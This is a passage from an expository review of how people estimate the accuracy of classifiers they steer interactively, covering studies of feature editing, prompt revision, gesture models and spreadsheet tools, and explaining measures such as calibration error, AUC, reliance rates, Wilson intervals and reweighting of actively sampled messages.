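Editing the features helped slightly on average with 500 labelled examples, a fifth of them in the development set, but hurt slightly with 5,000. The change in F1 also varied less with more data, its standard deviation falling from about 0.019 to 0.009. People training a personal message sorter usually have few labels, so they may gain from editing its words. In a smaller trial with only five training examples, editing also helped, but the classifiers still performed close to chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that labelling more examples may be a better use of people's time.

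Wu and colleagues also limit their conclusions to choosing features for sorting text into two categories. Their participants saw no explanation of how the model worked, and the model applied every decision they made. In the EluciDebug experiment, which started with ten labelled messages and explained each prediction, F1 generally rose as people gave more feedback. However, Wu and colleagues note that EluciDebug had no separate development set, so its users could have overfitted to the test data without any sign of it.

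### Giving the program its own evidence back

A user can also feed a program's mistake back to it, even if she never sees an accuracy score. Suppose that, by coincidence, the word "Tuesday" is much more common in the labelled hockey messages than in the baseball ones. The message sorter calculates an 80% probability that the word is useful and displays this estimate for the user to confirm or change. She has no opinion of her own, assumes the program has found a real pattern, and answers "80%".

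If the program treats the user's answer as independent evidence, it multiplies its own odds of four to one by hers, also four to one, and gets sixteen to one, or about 94%. But it has counted the same coincidence twice. If the screen now shows 94%, she may think that the program has learned something from her or that two sources agree.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, describe a problem they call double use of data. It can happen whenever a program shows people its training data, or what it has learned from that data, asks for feedback, and then treats the feedback as new information. A validation set gives little protection once users start changing the model in response to the validation results, and the risk grows the more freely they can respond.

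Their remedy is to work out what the user knew apart from what the program showed her. They assume that she combines the two rationally, using Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the odds from independent pieces of evidence. The program can then reverse her calculation:

odds from her own knowledge = odds she reports / odds the program showed her

For "Tuesday", this gives four divided by four, or one, so her answer leaves the probability at 80%. If she had reported odds of eight to one, her own knowledge would contribute a factor of two. The program would then move to eight to one, or 89%, instead of multiplying four by eight and reaching 97%.

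Daee and colleagues tested this with 48 students and researchers, and analysed the answers of 45. Their model predicted star ratings for kitchen products from words in the reviews. They trained it on 500 reviews and tested it on 4,649 others. It predicted a number rather than a class, but the same problem can arise when people help train a classifier by answering questions about words.

Participants used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 keywords was relevant to the rating. Each slider started at zero for 23 people and at the model's own estimate for the other 22, who knew this. The table gives the average squared error on the test reviews, where lower is better.

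| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
| Without any feedback | 1.835 |
| With answers from people whose sliders started at zero | 1.749 |
| With answers from people who saw the model's estimates | 1.744 |
| With those same answers after the correction | 1.705 |

People's knowledge improved the predictions in both groups, unlike in the study by Wu and colleagues. This is probably because this model had less to learn from, with 500 training reviews for 824 possible keywords, so ordinary knowledge of the words helped more.

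The correction reduced the error further for all 22 people who had seen the estimates. Their answers correlated with those estimates at 0.46, compared with 0.33 for people who had not seen them. For example, the model estimated the relevance of "heavy" at 0.20. People who saw that figure answered 0.36 on average, and people who did not see it answered 0.52.

Removing double use may not explain the whole improvement. After the correction, people's answers had about zero correlation with the model's estimates (−0.017). People who had never seen the estimates still partly agreed with them, presumably because some words really are informative, so an ideal correction should have left some agreement. Ten of the 22 also said they had not considered the estimates much, which conflicts with the assumption that people combined the estimates rationally with their own knowledge. The researchers do not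 report applying the same correction to the group that saw no estimates, which would have been a useful check because those people could not have copied anything.

The researchers also didn't ask participants how accurate they thought the model was. The experiment is evidence that a display can influence the training data through the user, but only indirect evidence that it affects her trust in the model. She could reasonably take the model's agreement with her as a good sign, although that agreement may partly reflect what the display showed her first.

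### Healthcare workers and a diabetes model

In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) measured trust before and after real retraining. They asked 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees to improve a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from medical records.

Half of the participants steered the model by hand, choosing which measurements it used, such as blood pressure or age, and setting upper and lower limits on the values. The other half saw a list of problems that the program had found in the data and chose which automatic corrections to apply. An earlier system, *EXMOS* (2024), had offered both methods together, so their separate effects on trust were unknown. Everyone had 10 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible and could retrain it repeatedly. A dashboard showed explanations of the model and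 a rating of its data quality.

Of those who steered by hand, 84% ended with a more accurate model than they started with, compared with 67% of those who used automatic corrections. The manual group's final models were also significantly more accurate (p < 0.001). On average, 71% of the manual group's attempts raised accuracy, compared with 51% in the automatic group, so people in both groups saw some of their changes fail.

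Trust ratings rose slightly in both groups, but neither rise was significant (p = 0.79 with manual steering and p = 0.40 with automatic), and the groups did not differ. People who steered by hand scored better on a test of how the system worked after steering than before (p = 0.019). The automatic group's improvement was not significant, but neither was the difference between the two groups.

Bhattacharya and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's trust ratings and the accuracy of their final models, either in the manual group (0.21) or in the automatic group (0.05). With 37 people in each group, this is weak evidence that trust and accuracy were unrelated. The manual group's result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5.

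Even a strong correlation would not have shown that participants trusted their models the right amount. If all participants overestimated their models' accuracy by 15 percentage points, those with better models would still trust them more. Nobody estimated accuracy as a percentage, so the study can't show whether participants overestimated or underestimated their models. The paper's main text also doesn't say which records the accuracy figures came from. If participants were raising a score on the same records the researchers used for the final comparison, some of the gain could be overfitting of the kind Wu and colleagues found. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that steering by experts may lead to overfitting.

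Participants' comments suggest that they based their trust partly on other things, such as the dashboard's data quality score. Several mentioned it, and one said it gave "more confidence to trust the predictions". But the score described only the training data. Cleaner data often helps a model, though a user could also raise the score by removing unusual patients of the kind the model will still have to classify in practice. Some people in the manual group worried about changing medical data at all, and some became sceptical when their changes made the model worse. These doubts could have offset any trust they gained from having control.

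### High satisfaction without improvement

People can change a language-model classifier by rewriting its instructions, without retraining it. The classifier still really changes, so the same questions arise. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people wrote and revised prompts for GPT-4o to sort tweets about the coronavirus into five levels of sentiment. They revised their prompts at least four times, looking at 10 or 50 labelled tweets in each round, but had no accuracy score. At the end, each person labelled 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers used these labels to score all of that person's prompts.

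Average accuracy barely changed over four revisions, from 54.2% with the first prompt to 54.6% with the last. Nine people ended with a more accurate classifier, ten with a less accurate one, and one with no change. Each prompt was scored on only 50 tweets, so many of these individual changes could be due to chance.

On seven-point scales, they nevertheless rated their satisfaction with the system's performance at 6.35 and its help in improving their prompt at 6.40. The second rating is hard to reconcile with the results, unless people meant that the tool was convenient or that their prompts were better written. Neither rating was an estimate of accuracy, and some participants came from the researchers' own networks and may have given higher ratings to be polite.

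People who saw 10 tweets per round were more satisfied than those who saw 50, though the difference was not significant. But accuracy improved for only three of the 10 people who saw 10 tweets, compared with six of the 10 who saw 50. If the difference in satisfaction is real, people who saw 10 tweets may have been happier because they saw fewer mistakes.

This study also reveals a problem with measuring accuracy by the user's own labels. If the user's standards move towards the classifier's, it will appear more accurate even though it hasn't changed. Participants who saw the language model's reasons for its labels agreed with one another more in their final hand labels than those who didn't. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations drew people towards the model's way of labelling. The first prompts of people who later saw explanations also scored higher, at 59% compared with 51%. The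 researchers put this down to chance, because those prompts came before anyone saw an explanation. But the labels used to score them came afterwards. If people had adopted the model's way of labelling by then, its first attempts would score higher against their labels.

### What a change in trust means when the model has changed too

When a model really retrains, its accuracy and people's trust in it can both change, so a change in trust can't be interpreted without knowing how accuracy changed. Suppose four people each improve a message sorter's accuracy on new messages from 77% to 85%, but only two of them raise their estimate of its accuracy.

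| User | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85% | 85% | 8 points too high | None |
| Ben | 77% | 77% | None | 8 points too low |
| Carla | 70% | 80% | 7 points too low | 5 points too low |
| Dev | 80% | 95% | 3 points too high | 10 points too high |

A trust questionnaire would record "no change" for Ana and Ben, whose beliefs stayed the same, and "higher trust" for Carla and Dev, who became more confident. It would not show that Ana's beliefs became accurate and Carla's moved closer to the truth, while Ben's became inaccurate and Dev's moved further from the truth.

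The healthcare workers could therefore have been like Ana, like Ben or a mixture of the two. They may also have had opinions about medical AI that 10 minutes of steering could not change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which concerns systems that learn from users' feedback, cites work by Zhang and others in which people often kept trusting a system after updates made it worse. People whose trust stays the same when a model gets worse aren't following its accuracy closely, so unchanged trust after an improvement is poor evidence that people judged the improvement correctly.

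Higher trust after a real improvement is also hard to interpret, because trust might have risen without the improvement. In the textbook experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, people's estimates rose over three rounds although the classifier never changed. A study could test this by giving half the participants real updates and the other half sham ones. If estimates rose equally in both groups, people would be responding to the passage of time or to the expectation that the classifier would learn. If estimates rose more with real updates, people would be noticing at least some of the improvement.

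Wang and colleagues came close to measuring whether such estimates are correct. Their participants spent 15 minutes building a comment filter with each of the three methods. After each one, they looked for three minutes at how the filter had done on the comments they had labelled at the start, then filled in a questionnaire about using it. If the researchers had asked "What percentage do you think it gets right?" before showing the result, they would have had 111 estimates, three from each participant, to compare with measured accuracy.

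## Observation of people building classifiers for their own use

People who build a classifier for their own use set the goal, choose or produce much of the data, and decide when the result is good enough. Researchers who observe them do not control how they steer the training or what the display shows, so the researchers can seldom prove what caused a person's belief about the classifier's accuracy. But they can see what evidence people look for when no experimenter chooses it for them.

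In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) followed seven composers, 21 students and a professional cellist as they built models that respond to gestures, using Wekinator, a program for making gesture-controlled instruments. The user performs a gesture while specifying the output it should produce, trains a model in a few seconds, tries it, and then usually edits the training examples and retrains.

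The composers met every week for ten weeks. They mostly built instruments in which a neural network turned movements into continuous settings for a sound synthesiser. These models therefore had no categories, and often there was no right answer. Each student built one such instrument and one classifier that triggered different sounds. The cellist used a bow with built-in sensors and built eight classifiers to recognise things such as its direction, speed and whether it was touching the string.

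### Two ways to test a gesture model

Besides direct testing, Wekinator offers a cross-validation score, which estimates accuracy without a separate test set. Given 100 labelled gestures, the program might divide them into ten groups of ten. It trains a model on nine groups, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until it has tested on each group once. The score is the average accuracy across the ten tests. The program tests each model only on examples left out of that model's training, but all the examples come from the same collection.

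| | Average retrainings per task | Average cross-validations per task | Average direct tests per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composers | Not counted | None | Not counted, but their only method |
| Students | 4.1 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Cellist | 3.7 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers asked the cellist to try and rate every version, which partly explains how many direct tests she ran. They did not ask the composers or students to do this, but both groups still preferred direct testing.

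The five students who commented on cross-validation treated a high score as reliable evidence that a model worked. One wrote that he checked whether Wekinator "thought that my model was a good one" and then usually tried the model himself. The cellist used cross-validation mainly to compare several algorithms on the same examples, since it took about a second.

### High scores for useless models

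After the study, Fiebrink and colleagues calculated the cross-validation accuracy of every version of the cellist's classifiers and compared it with the rating from 1 to 10 that she had given it. Six of the eight tasks had at least three versions. Of these, accuracy and rating tended to rise together for bow speed (correlation 0.65) and articulation (0.93). They tended to move in opposite directions for horizontal position (−0.59), vertical position (−0.44), bow direction (−0.74) and whether the bow was on the string (−0.50).

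Faulty training data explains the negative correlations. In an early version of the horizontal-position classifier, every example of one class had the wrong label. The algorithm could fit these examples easily, so the score was high, but the classifier was useless. The researchers think that in the other three tasks the cellist unknowingly varied something else along with the class, such as the string she was playing.

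Suppose she records every down-bow on the highest string and every up-bow on the lowest. A model that detects only the string will score close to 100% in cross-validation, because the examples kept back for testing have the same pattern. But when she plays an up-bow on the highest string, the model classifies it as a down-bow. She then adds examples of both directions on every string. This makes the task harder, and the score might drop to 90%, but she rates the model higher because it now has to recognise direction.

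In the film-review study by Wu and colleagues, the development score became misleading as people kept using it. A cross-validation score can be wrong even on the first attempt if the examples are wrong. Scores for successive versions are also hard to compare, because each comes from a different set of examples. Testing on a separate recording with correct labels and both bow directions on every string would have exposed these faults.

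The six correlations are weak evidence of how often this happens. The number of retrainings varied greatly between the cellist's tasks (standard deviation 6.8), so one or two tasks probably account for most of the retrainings, and some correlations may rest on only three or four versions. If two normally distributed measures are unrelated, three pairs of values still give a correlation stronger than 0.5 in either direction two times in three, and four pairs do so half the time.

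The mislabelled class is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a correlation. The cellist found the problem, which the score didn't reflect, by playing, so in this case her hands-on impression was a better guide than the score.

Her ratings also reflected more than accuracy, so a version could deserve a higher rating from her without being more accurate. For horizontal position, she wanted the label to change cleanly once during a stroke, and cared less about exactly where it changed. She was dissatisfied when a classifier gave the right label but also gave high probabilities to wrong ones, and once exclaimed, "Come on, be more sure than that!"

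### When users choose the tests

Users who test a classifier directly find only the problems that their tests happen to trigger. If the cellist had played every test stroke on the string she used for training, she would not have found that the classifier confused string with direction. Even a few well-chosen tests leave the classifier's accuracy uncertain. A classifier that is right 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 20 random gestures in a row right.

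Users also adapt to the model while they test it. Some composers and students searched for gestures that produced good results and then practised them, much as they would a traditional instrument. Twelve students changed their choice of gestures because the model failed on the original ones or did something useful with a new one. Two other students and most of the composers chose their gestures entirely by exploring what the model did.

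This can be a real improvement for a performer. She chooses which gestures to use on stage, so practising the ones the classifier recognises raises its true accuracy. The cellist also improved her playing. When a classifier kept confusing two bouncing strokes, spiccato and ricochet, she found that her spiccato was too similar to her ricochet and corrected it.

The user of a message sorter has no such control over the input, because other people write the messages. Learning which kinds of message it handles well can raise her estimate of its accuracy without making it more accurate.

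In *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018) describe this mutual adaptation as a general obstacle to evaluation, since the system learns from the person while the person adjusts to the system. They reviewed 19 papers on interactive systems and found that many of the evaluations relied on subjective measures such as satisfaction, ease of use and trust. They also point out that researchers can't always measure accuracy, because some tasks have no agreed correct answers.

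The students' ratings of their own classifiers don't show whether they judged accuracy correctly, because the researchers did not check the ratings against an independent test. On a five-point scale, the students' average agreement was 4.9 that their classifiers were reliable and 4.6 that their models had learned what they wanted. Many had changed their gestures to suit the model before answering, so a high rating may reflect a revised and easier task. They also answered as part of a graded assignment, although the grade depended on completing it thoughtfully and not on how well the classifiers worked.

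All the students later used Wekinator successfully in a concert, which suggests that the software met their needs. But some may have performed with models other than the ones they had rated, and a successful concert doesn't show how often a classifier made mistakes that the performer could work around.

### Confidence and coverage in a spreadsheet

Wekinator users had to find a model's weak spots by trying gestures. *Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets* (Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues, 2015) presents BrainCel, a program built for people without training in statistics. It is meant to show users where the model is weak. The user selects spreadsheet rows that she believes are correct and adds them to the training set. The program then fills an empty cell with the most common value from the most similar training rows, or with their average if the column contains numbers.

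BrainCel colours each row by its average distance from those similar rows, from green for close to red for distant. Bar charts compare the values in each column of the training set with those in the whole spreadsheet, so the user can see, for example, that she has given the program too few examples of one species of iris. Two line graphs show the history of the session. One tracks how much the training set differs from the whole spreadsheet, and the other, labelled "confusion", tracks the average distance used to set the colours.

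These displays can help a user choose what to teach next, but they are poor guides to accuracy. Green means only that the training set contains similar rows. If three of a green row's five nearest neighbours belong to one species and two to another, the prediction may be little better than a coin toss, however close the neighbours are. The row would be just as green if the user had mislabelled all five.

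The "confusion" graph has the same weakness. Adding a training row can bring a row's nearest neighbours closer but can't push them further away, so the line usually falls or stays level as the user teaches the program more rows, even if her answers are wrong. Sarkar and colleagues left the vertical axis unlabelled so that people would notice whether the line went up or down and ignore the exact values. The missing labels could make it easier to mistake a falling line for rising accuracy.

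The column charts could also fail to show a fault like the cellist's. Her examples might include the right share of down-bows and of notes on each string, so both charts would look fine even if she had played every down-bow on the same string.

Sarkar and colleagues tested BrainCel with seven people from humanities departments. Each filled in one spreadsheet without the extra displays, then another with them. All seven completed both with correct values in under 45 minutes. One participant asked about a misclassified row in the plain version, then asked about the full version, "It's gotten that correct, but why is it still not confident about it?" That person could evidently tell correctness and confidence apart. But everyone used the plain version first, so practice may have contributed to such questions. The study varied the display while people steered a real model, but it recorded their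 difficulties and did not compare their beliefs about the model's accuracy with its actual accuracy.

### Judging a filter made with a language model

Direct testing is still common among people who work with language models. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they evaluate products built on these models. Their practices included "vibe checks", informal tests that rely on a person's impression of the outputs. van der Maden and colleagues defend these checks as necessary because model outputs vary and quality is hard to define. This defence is less convincing for classification, the main task of only one of the 19, because people can count right and wrong labels once they agree on the categories.

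Participants in the tweet-labelling study by He and colleagues described similar habits. One usually rewrote a prompt three to five times "until I got an output that I like". Stopping at the first output that looks good favours lucky results. Suppose a prompt labels 70% of messages correctly, and its author tests each version on three new messages. A version will label all three correctly about 34% of the time. Even if rewriting never changes the accuracy, she has an 88% chance of seeing three correct labels out of three at least once within five versions.

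He and colleagues suggest that people label 50 to 100 items by hand before they start, and that the program then hide those items and show only the classifier's accuracy on them. This would give users a much better guide than a few examples, although the hidden items would be a development set, not a test set.

Among the recent studies, *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) offers the closest comparison between how accurate people believe their classifier is and how accurate it is on held-out data. The researchers asked 16 students to build filters for YouTube comments, such as one for political hate speech. Each student labelled 200 comments, and the researchers kept 100 of these for the final test. The students then revised a filter three times by picking a mistake to fix, reviewing common patterns of failure or editing the filter's description. For comparison, an automatic method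 revised the same starting filter for three rounds.

Participants thought that steering had improved the filter more than the automatic method had, and all 16 preferred to steer. On the test comments, steering was ahead by less than one point on both published measures. Accuracy rose from 57.0% to 63.8% with steering and 63.0% without it, and F1 rose from 0.710 to 0.756 with steering and 0.749 without it. The labels of these two measures may be swapped, because the average F1 can't exceed the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall, which is only about 0.65 for the steered filters.

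The participants were therefore right that the filters they steered had improved, but the test gives little support to their belief that steering worked better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few memorable examples or the effort people had put in may have biased them. People may also have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, which a count of errors would not show. Some also changed their minds about what the filter should catch. If the test labels still reflected their earlier views, a filter that followed their new ones would have scored lower even though it did what they wanted.

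People can also underrate a prompt. In the earlier comparison of labelling, rules and prompts by Wang and colleagues, prompts gave the highest F1, 0.105 above rules and 0.141 above labelling, though overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Yet some participants lost confidence in their prompts because of mistakes they couldn't explain. One had pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the filter still let it through. Another's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Participants had no clear favourite when they ranked the three methods for real use. Some valued the transparency of rules or found labelling less tiring, so the ranking doesn't necessarily show that they misjudged the prompts.

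In the second *Promptimizer* study, ten YouTube creators used a version called Puffin on comments from their own channels for three weeks. They made 41 filters, and most thought the program worked well. One said, "the more you refine, the more accurate the results are". Another judged a new filter fairly accurate after seeing that the program had added sensible rules to its description. They also noticed some obvious failures, such as a filter for comments unrelated to the video, which hardly worked because Puffin had no information about the videos. Wang and colleagues collected ratings and interviews, but did not compare the creators' impressions with accuracy on held-out comments.

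The creators' weekly tasks included reviewing the comments their filters had caught. This is a good way to find harmless comments caught by mistake, but it can't reveal unwanted ones that got through. Suppose a video has 1,000 comments, 50 of them hateful, and the filter catches 25, of which 20 are hateful. A creator who reads the caught comments sees that 80% were caught correctly. She would have to read the other 975 to discover that the filter missed 30 hateful ones. Puffin let creators open those too, but reading them all would defeat the purpose of the filter.

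Such omissions are even harder to notice when other people use the filter. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 people who make custom feeds for the social network Bluesky. These feeds select posts for anyone who subscribes, mostly by matching keywords or hashtags. Their creators get little feedback and lack detailed data on how subscribers respond to individual posts. They can see how many likes a feed has, but a popular feed may still leave out many relevant posts. Subscribers are unlikely to report posts they never saw, so creators have to search for missed posts themselves.

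## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

A user can misjudge how often her message sorter is right, and she can misjudge which messages it has got wrong. For overall accuracy, the simplest measure is the signed error:

signed error = estimated accuracy − true accuracy

If she estimates that the sorter files 90% of new messages correctly and it actually files 85%, her signed error is +5 percentage points. The error is positive when she overestimates the sorter and negative when she underestimates it.

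The average signed error shows whether a group tends to overestimate or underestimate accuracy, but individual errors can cancel out. For Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, the invented users whose sorters improved from 77% to 85%, the average was +1 point before the improvement and −0.75 after, which looks like nearly perfect judgment both times. If we ignore the signs, their average error grew from 4.5 to 5.75 points.

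When people judge classifiers of different accuracy, researchers can also fit a line that predicts estimated accuracy from true accuracy. A slope of 1 means estimates rise point for point with true accuracy. With a slope of 0.4, a classifier that is 10 points better gets estimates only 4 points higher. This can happen even if the group's average signed error is zero.

### Two users who both say 80%

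Suppose the sorter files ten messages and gets eight right. User A is 80% sure of every output. User B is 95% sure of each right output and 20% sure of each wrong one, so B's average confidence is also (8 × 95% + 2 × 20%) / 10 = 80%. Both users have a signed error of zero, but only B can tell which outputs are likely to be wrong.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, tells them apart:

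Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*c* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of outputs, *c* is the user's confidence in an output, and *o* is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is zero.

User A: (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16

User B: (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.01

To draw a calibration curve, the researcher groups outputs by the user's stated confidence and plots the share that were right in each group. For a perfectly calibrated user, every point lies on the diagonal. A's only point is on the diagonal, while B's two points are off it because all the outputs she rated 95% were right and all those she rated 20% were wrong. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and results, weighted by the size of each group. It is 0 for A and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08 for B, so A scores better even though B's judgments are far more useful.

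Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. B has an AUC of 1, while A has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing, because every comparison is a tie.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Someone who knows only that a classifier is 95% accurate, and says "95%" every time, scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. That is better than A's 0.16, although she knows no more than A about which outputs are wrong. When people steer different classifiers, researchers should therefore compare each person's score with the score she would get by always stating her classifier's true accuracy.

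A calibration curve needs many judgments. If a perfectly calibrated user is 80% sure of each of ten outputs, the share that are correct will still differ from 80% by about 10 points on average, just by chance. These chance differences increase the expected calibration error, even though the user is perfectly calibrated.

### Comparing people's confidence with the model's

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) calculated calibration error and AUC for both people and models. Their 301 participants read a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Participants could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers took from its internal probabilities. The calibration gap is the difference between the calibration errors of people and models, and the discrimination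 gap is the difference between their AUCs.

Both gaps were large when people read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people's confidence. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

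The gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence, for example when an answer the model was unsure of began with "I am not sure". The researchers found this by selecting responses whose wording happened to match, so the effect still needs a direct test. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, apparently because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. People sorting their own email usually do know enough.

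Steyvers and colleagues tested models that newer ones have since replaced, and deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, so people who expected them to do as well as they do on ordinary questions would have overestimated them. The participants didn't steer a model, but the same comparison would work for a message sorter. If the sorter's confidence bars have an AUC of 0.8 and its user's judgments have an AUC of 0.6, she is failing to use information on her screen.

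### What a trust rating leaves out

A trust rating can't show whether a user overestimates or underestimates the classifier's accuracy, or by how much, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to a particular accuracy. A single rating of the whole system also can't distinguish user A from user B.

Trust questionnaires also cover more than accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues averaged ratings of three statements, one of which was "It is easy to follow what the system does." A simple but inaccurate classifier could score well on that statement. The questionnaire in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) included a statement about whether the AI keeps the user's best interests in mind.

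People's ratings of how much they rely on an AI don't reliably predict their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI tended to follow its advice more often, but their ratings explained only 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

### Counting reliance on right and wrong outputs separately

Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems*, argue that a good system should lead users to accept its right outputs and reject its wrong ones. Two shares measure this:

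right outputs kept = number of right outputs the user keeps / number of right outputs

wrong outputs changed = number of wrong outputs the user changes / number of wrong outputs

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 messages correctly, and two users each change 20 labels. The first changes 16 wrong labels and 4 right ones, which raises accuracy to 92%. The second changes a fifth of the wrong labels (4) and a fifth of the right ones (16), which lowers accuracy to 68%. A study that reported only the number of changes would show no difference between the two users.

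Keeping a right output may not show reliance, because the user might have chosen the same label herself. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. They count only cases in which the advice could change whether the person was right:

relative AI reliance = times she switches to right advice / times she was wrong and the advice was right

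relative self-reliance = times she keeps her right answer / times she was right and the advice was wrong

In a test of these measures, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. About half saw only the AI's advice, and the rest also saw highlighted words that explained it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with them. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them, and average trust was 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7. From the trust ratings alone, the explanations would have appeared to have no effect.

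Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that alone would have lowered self-reliance significantly, and they found no significant drop. But their data are too imprecise to rule out that people simply followed the AI more often. Self-reliance was about 2 points lower with explanations, and given the standard errors, the true drop could be as large as 10 points, about the size of the rise in AI reliance.

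Other experiments show why both figures matter. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based ones, but lowered self-reliance compared with no explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overruled wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%), so the improvement isn't evidence that they got better at spotting errors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) report that people often fail to tell right advice from wrong, and that explanations have rarely helped as much as researchers hoped.

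Readers have to check how each study defines its terms, because researchers use several names for the same behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, reports that when someone starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one, some researchers call it "appropriate reliance" and others "beneficial over-reliance".

### Separating too much reliance from reliance on the wrong outputs

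Accepting a wrong output can still be a user's best choice if everything she can see suggests that the classifier is more likely to be right than she is. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. Suppose a user who sees only subject lines disagrees with her two-category sorter on 100 messages. The sorter is right on 90% of the 50 messages where its confidence is high and on 30% of the 50 where its confidence is low.

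| Strategy | Follows the sorter | Messages right |
|---|---|---|
| Always trusts herself | 0 of 100 | 40 |
| Always follows the sorter | 100 of 100 | 60 |
| Follows it only when its confidence is high | 50 of 100 | 80 |
| Best possible result if she follows it 70 times | 70 of 100 | 72 |
| What she does: follows 40 high-confidence and 30 low-confidence outputs | 70 of 100 | 60 |

The most she could gain over the better fixed strategy is 80 − 60 = 20 messages. Guo and colleagues divide what she loses into two parts:

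reliance loss = (80 − 72) / 20 = 0.4

discrimination loss = (72 − 60) / 20 = 0.6

She follows the sorter too often, but she loses more by following it on the wrong messages, so telling her to trust it less would fix only the smaller problem.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test, and the original researchers had suspected that explanations made participants rely too much on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of their loss in performance came from failing to tell when to follow it. In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and did better when they stated a probability than when they had to say yes or no. This is a good reason to ask people for their confidence as well as their decision.

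The ideal decision-maker is the weak point of this method. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues calculated her score as if she had already learned from the cases she was judging, which sets the standard too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. They report that a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions.

### A sealed test set or a random audit

All these measures depend on knowing which outputs are right. A researcher can set aside a test set before training begins, which avoids inflated scores like the one Wu and colleagues found. This works if the test items resemble the data the classifier will be used on and their labels are correct.

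To check whether a user's idea of the right label has changed during training, the researcher can ask her to relabel part of the test set at the end without seeing the classifier's outputs. The researcher then scores the first and last versions of the classifier against both the original and the new labels.

Someone without a test set can audit her classifier after training. She picks 100 new messages at random, labels them without looking at the classifier's labels, and counts how often they agree. If 85 agree, the Wilson interval gives the range of true accuracies that fits this result:

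(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.85, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 91%. A user who had estimated 90% might be right, but one who had estimated 97% was almost certainly too optimistic. If 340 of 400 messages are classified correctly, the interval narrows to between 81% and 88%. The Wilson formula also works for small audits. If all 20 messages in an audit are classified correctly, it gives 84% to 100%, whereas the simplest textbook formula would give exactly 100%.

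The interval allows only for luck in the choice of messages, not for labelling mistakes or a change in the kind of messages she receives. It also applies only to the version she audited. If she corrects the 15 errors and retrains, she needs new messages to measure the new version.

### Reweighting the messages the program asked about

In active learning, the user has already labelled many messages, but the program chose them because they were hard to classify. Reweighting can correct for this if the program records how likely it was to choose each message and what it predicted before learning from the user's label.

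Take a mailbox of 800 easy messages and 200 hard ones. The program randomly picks 100 of each, and gets 97 of the easy ones and 62 of the hard ones right. The raw score is 159 out of 200, or 79.5%. But each easy message it picked stands for eight in the mailbox, and each hard one stands for two:

(97 × 8 + 62 × 2) / 1,000 = 90%

The method, which Horvitz and Thompson published for surveys in 1952, weights each message by one divided by its chance of selection. The estimate is provably right on average if every message had some chance of selection and that chance is known. Ordinary uncertainty sampling breaks this condition because it never picks the easiest messages, and no weighting can make up for their absence. A program can avoid the problem by choosing some of the messages it asks about at random.

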